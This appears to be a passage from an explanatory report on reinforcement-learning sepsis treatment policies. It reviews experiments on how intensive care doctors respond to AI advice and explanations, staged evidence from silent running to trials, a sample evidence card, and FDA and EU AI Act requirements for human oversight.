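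Auditors can also test the explanation method by having the developers train a second policy with a deliberate fault, such as giving more fluid to patients in even-numbered beds, and provide the usual explanations for it. If the auditors don't find the fault, they shouldn't rely on the same kind of explanations to approve the real policy.

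## Putting the policy before users, trials and regulators

Auditors who use a planted fault to test an explanation have time to look for errors, but a doctor with a deteriorating patient may read the same explanation for a few seconds or skip it. Two research groups, one in Pittsburgh and one in London, have shown recommendations to intensive care doctors and recorded what the doctors did. Their results are easy to misread because a doctor who trusts advice may not follow it, and following it may not improve the decision.

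### What advice and explanations change

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive care clinicians from one American hospital system each decided how to treat four patients, using real medical records. They made the first decision without advice, and for the other three they saw recommendations from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had retrained on newer records. The first display gave only the recommended treatment. The second added a chart of the measurements that determined the patient's state in the model. The third ranked five treatments by Q-value and used colour to show how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients. The researchers picked moments when the policy disagreed with usual practice.

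The clinicians thought better of the advice when it came with an explanation. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than without it. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they had no advice. With 72 advised decisions and 24 unadvised ones, the 95% interval for the difference between those percentages runs from roughly −14 to 30 percentage points, so the advice may not have changed how often they chose that treatment. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the difference in ratings.

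Half of the clinicians adapted the advice, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or waiting a couple of hours before acting. Seven ignored every recommendation, three accepted or rejected each one as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of it. Some objections stemmed from how the developers had set up the problem. The third of the five fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven said they wanted to examine the patient first, for example with an ultrasound, which would give them information the policy never had.

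When doctors negotiate with a policy by following only part of its recommendation, its estimated value becomes unreliable, because the estimate assumes that they follow the policy in full. Suppose the policy recommends little fluid and an early vasopressor, with an estimated survival of 82%, while usual practice is plenty of fluid and a later vasopressor, with 80%. A doctor who accepts the small amount of fluid but delays the drug leaves her patient with neither treatment for a while. Nobody has estimated survival under that mixture, and it could be well below 80%.

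*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a larger experiment, in which 86 intensive care doctors each set doses for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or the suggestion with a chart of the most important measurements. The table shows how far their doses moved from those of doctors who saw the same patients without extra information:

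| Extra information | Shift in fluid (ml/hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The suggestion clearly influenced the doctors, but explaining it had no measurable additional effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow explained advice, so a hospital can't learn much about an explanation's effect by asking whether doctors like it. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the doses improved, because nobody knew the right dose for these patients.

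Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured the quality of decisions. They first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions, each with one of three types of advice. Physicians who got a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Those who got a less prescriptive type of advice chose the optimal treatment 42.9% of the time.

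High agreement would have been a bad result here. Sivaraman and colleagues think even weak recommendations helped by prompting physicians to reconsider their first assessment. But these figures only compare types of advice, so they don't show that the physicians did better than they would have alone. A hospital should also check how the researchers decided which treatment was optimal.

Advice may have more effect where clinicians already see several reasonable options. In the case study *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians resisted advice on routine matters, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all, more than advice on how much fluid to give. Seeing what their peers had done led many to question their first choice. The researchers suggest testing these cues in a quantitative experiment.

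### Whether doctors catch dangerous advice

For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues built a mock ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses. They asked whether the doctors would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The article's headline figure of 92% also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

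If 5% of a policy's recommendations were unsafe and doctors reacted as they did on the mock ward, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe ones and 276 of the 950 safe ones. Eight or nine unsafe doses would still reach patients. In practice, doctors might become less watchful, because unsafe advice would be much rarer than on the mock ward, where it made up a third of the cases.

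The doctors probably recognized the unsafe doses because they were absurd, and don't seem to have relied on the explanations to spot them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. It settled on each type of explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could easily be chance with so few doctors. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

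That is reassuring about absurd doses, but a dose 30% too high for a patient with a weak heart would be harder to spot. The policy is also supposed to help most when it departs from what doctors would do, and in those cases a doctor's own judgement is a poor guide to whether the advice is right.

### Showing doctors how sure the policy is

These experiments provide little evidence on whether a measure of uncertainty would help. In the prescribing experiment, the suggestions came without any range, and the researchers thought that adding one might have made doctors more willing to follow them. On the mock ward, one of the four explanations described how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than the alternatives', which isn't a measure of certainty. The doctors also saw all four explanations at once, so the effect of this one can't be separated from the others'.

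The coloured chart in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* gave clinicians some idea of how much data there was for each treatment, but overall agreement stayed at about 42%. One clinician dropped a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing how few others had done so, while another was "highly suspect of what other people do".

*Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks for a clinician's opinion when five networks disagree strongly. In tests, it did so for 13% of simulated cases and 40% of ovarian cancer cases. A computer model gave the opinions in place of clinicians, so the tests measured how often the system would interrupt a doctor, but not whether the interruptions would improve treatment.

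A better experiment would show doctors a mixture of well-supported and poorly supported recommendations, half the time with the number of similar patients and half the time without. Suppose that without the number, doctors reject 40% of both kinds, and with it, they reject 20% of the well-supported recommendations and 60% of the poorly supported ones. If there are equally many of each kind, overall agreement is 60% either way, so a study that reported only overall agreement would miss the number's large effect on which recommendations doctors follow.

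### From silent running to a trial

None of these experiments could show whether patients would live longer. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review by Yunfan Zhao, arranges the evidence for a policy in six stages. The first four use existing records: setting up the problem, checking whether the data can support the comparison, estimating the policy's value, and testing how robust the result is. The last two are a prospective study of new patients and monitoring after launch.

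A prospective study can start with *silent running*, in which the policy receives live data but nobody treating the patient sees its advice. This exposes practical faults that tests on old records miss. For example, a database may list a lactate result under 08:00, when the nurse took the sample, although the laboratory didn't report it until 09:30. A policy that used the result at 08:15 in testing won't have it at that time on a real ward. Silent running also shows how often current patients are unlike those in the records. It can't show how following the advice would affect them, because they all get their usual treatment.

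The AI Clinician has been through a version of this stage. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry *AI Clinician XP2*, the first study, XP1, showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive care doctors. It let the researchers connect the system to live electronic records and check its safety on current British patients. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists what appears to be the same study, with a planned enrolment of 15, but gives no results.

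The next study, XP2, would run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units in London. It is an observational study of whether the system can work on a busy ward, with a planned enrolment of 64 doctors and patients in total. Imperial College London describes it as preparation for a large randomised trial. The 2026 copy of XP2's registry entry lists the study as "not yet enrolling". Eight years after the best-known policy in the field was first published, that entry contains no trial results showing whether it saves lives. The OVISS vasopressin rule has not yet been tested in a trial either.

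A policy for type 2 diabetes has got further. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to model how blood glucose responds to insulin. The policy was trained by trial and error on this model while also learning to imitate doctors' doses. This training was offline because all the trial and error took place on simulated patients.

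Wang and colleagues then tested the policy in stages. On 40 past patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.18 units of insulin on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. After a second retrospective test and a trial run in the hospital's computer system, they used the policy to treat 16 patients. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and no patient had severe low blood sugar.

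The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the policy. Doctors usually adjust insulin for hospital patients with high glucose, and many of these patients would have improved without the policy. Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. If each patient on the policy had a 17% chance of a severe episode, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 16. The trial did show that doctors could use such a policy on a real ward and that a larger trial would be reasonable.

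Glucose responds within hours, so a small trial is informative. Less risky systems are even easier to test. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* reports the REINFORCE trial, in which a program personalised text messages encouraging people to take their medicine. The outcome was adherence, recorded by electronic pill bottles. A badly chosen message does little harm, so a program can learn by trying messages out, an approach nobody would accept for vasopressors.

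A sepsis trial with survival as its outcome needs about 2,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in survival from 80% to 83%. That assumes doctors follow the policy. If they follow only half its advice and the gain shrinks to 1.5 points, each group needs about 10,800. Researchers therefore have good reason to study doctors' reactions before the trial. In a period of supervised use, doctors could write down their own plan, see the advice, and then record their final decision. Without a record of the original plan, a hospital can't tell whether the advice changed the decision or matched what the doctor already intended to do.

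The trial should usually randomise wards or months instead of individual patients, because a doctor who sees the advice for one patient may apply it to another who is supposed to get usual care.

After launch, deaths reveal problems too slowly to be relied on. A unit with 100 sepsis patients a month and a true mortality of 20% can see monthly rates from about 12% to 28% by chance, so an increase of three percentage points could easily go unnoticed. *The Evidence Ladder* recommends also monitoring the mix of recommendations, how often doctors override them, and the quality of the data. A hospital could agree to suspend the policy if the share of poorly supported recommendations doubled. It should also expect the policy to affect the data used to evaluate it, since new records will contain few alternative treatments if nearly every doctor follows the advice.

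### An evidence card

*The Evidence Ladder* also proposes an *evidence card*, a standard record of what developers have established about a policy and what remains unknown. The card includes at least two types of off-policy estimate where feasible, with confidence intervals, the effective sample size, how far the policy departs from clinicians' behaviour, and the share of decisions outside reliable data support. Developers must also name the highest stage the policy has reached.

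Here is a short card for an invented policy:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Start a vasopressor now or wait, during the first six hours of septic shock; the doctor decides |
| Objective | Survival at 90 days, with no other rewards |
| Records | 24,000 stays at six hospitals; the latest 6,000 kept for testing |
| Important information missing | When doctors drained the source of infection |
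| Survival under current practice | 78.0% |
| Gain by weighted importance sampling | 1.9 points (95% interval −0.2 to 4.0) |
| Gain by fitted Q-evaluation | 2.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 4.1) |
| Effective sample size | 1,150 of 6,000 |
| Decisions that differ from usual practice | 12% |
| Decisions outside reliable support | 7% overall, 31% for the sickest tenth of patients |
| Gain if doctors make those decisions | 0.9 points by fitted Q-evaluation (95% interval −0.3 to 2.1) |
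| Hidden cause needed to remove the gain | One that changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.2 |
| Highest stage reached | Analysis of past records |

The card shows that about 1.7 of the 2.6 points a developer would quote to sell this policy come from decisions with little support in the records, which are concentrated among the sickest patients. If doctors make those decisions instead, the interval for the remaining gain includes zero. A hospital could reasonably run the policy silently, with no recommendation in the poorly supported cases, but it does not yet have grounds for letting the policy's advice affect patients' care.

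Readers can't interpret the share of decisions outside reliable support without a definition of support. In this example, a decision counts as supported if at least 20 different patients in that state received the recommended action. Lowering the threshold to five might reduce the share outside support from 7% to 2% without any change in the policy or the data. The card should state the threshold, and the hospital should choose it before seeing the results.

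Zhao doesn't present the card as a certificate or a score. The card can't correct a bad set-up, and the review doesn't test whether committees make better decisions with it.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to treat disease as a medical device unless it meets four legal criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on how to interpret them. The agency issued it on 6 January and replaced it with a new version on 29 January, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes. To stay outside device regulation, software for health professionals must:

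- not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment;
- work with ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines;
- support or recommend a decision without directing it;
- enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

A sepsis policy could fail several of these tests. The FDA counts repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and would presumably treat a continuous blood pressure trace the same way. Software that outputs one specific treatment fails the third criterion. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate, but in sepsis several options often are.

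The fourth criterion is especially hard to meet in intensive care. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which covers the 6 January version, explains that the FDA doubts whether a professional can independently review the basis of advice when the decision is time-critical. The agency hasn't defined "time-critical". According to the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

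Even without time pressure, it's unclear what an independent review of a learned policy would involve. A doctor can check the patient's readings and compare the advice with a guideline, but she can't check the outcomes of the similar past patients behind the advice, or tell whether there were 900 of them or only six. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* summarises the fourth criterion as including relevant "knowns/unknowns" about the patient. A missing lactate result would be an obvious example, and developers could reasonably report the number of similar cases too.

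None of the four criteria requires a numerical statement of uncertainty, and the guidance isn't legally binding. Software that fails a criterion remains under device regulation rather than being banned. The guidance doesn't set out what evidence a device would then need, and FDA reviewers could still ask for uncertainty intervals.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to understand their output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, limitations, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires a design that people can "effectively" oversee during use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers should be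 able to understand what the system can and can't do.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the law as amended up to 27 July 2026 by the Digital Omnibus package. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws in Annex I. Medical devices come under Annex I, so the later date would probably apply to a policy that recommends drug doses.

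Neither article requires a confidence interval, or a probability next to each recommendation. The closest requirement is that the instructions state a level of accuracy. That measure suits a program that diagnoses disease better than one that recommends treatment, because a diagnosis can turn out to be right or wrong, but nobody learns what would have happened to a patient on another dose. A developer could report 90% agreement with clinicians as "accuracy" without showing whether the policy helps patients.

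The EU AI Act may indirectly encourage better reporting. Article 8, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires compliance to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If hospitals and journals came to expect uncertainty intervals and counts of similar patients, developers might find it harder to defend leaving them out.

Both sets of rules rely heavily on a person recognizing bad advice, so regulators could ask developers to show that people can do this. An experiment like the one on the mock ward would provide that evidence if it included subtle errors as well as extreme doses. It should also report how much good advice the doctors rejected, because otherwise a doctor who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

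### Whether a trial makes explanations unnecessary

Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown they help. Some researchers think the same standard should apply to learned policies. *The Evidence Ladder* warns that a plausible explanation produced after the fact isn't evidence of how a system reached its advice, and cites a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam on the "false hope" of current explanation methods. Good results on past records can't replace a trial either. Festor and colleagues mention an alert system for acute kidney injury that did well on past data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

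Doctors seem to share this view, though not very strongly. In the prescribing experiment, they rated how important randomised trials were to their use of an AI system at 3.33 out of 5, compared with 3.01 for observational evidence. Several clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* said their trust would depend on rigorous evidence about outcomes.

A trial measures the average effect of one version of the policy on the patients who took part, which is less than a hospital needs to know. If developers retrain the policy the following year, the result may no longer apply, and nobody can run a 5,000-patient trial for every update. A positive average can also hide harm to a small group. Someone also has to decide which policy deserves a trial, and a readable policy lets experts find dangerous rules before any patient is exposed to them.

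These are good reasons for auditors to insist on explanations before and after a trial, but weaker reasons for showing doctors one with every recommendation. In experiments so far, doing that raised doctors' opinion of the advice without clearly changing what they did. A large trial could settle the matter cheaply by showing half the doctors using the policy only the recommendation, and telling the other half how many similar patients had received that treatment and how they fared as well. The difference in deaths would probably be too small to detect, but the researchers could see whether the second group rejected more of the poorly supported advice.
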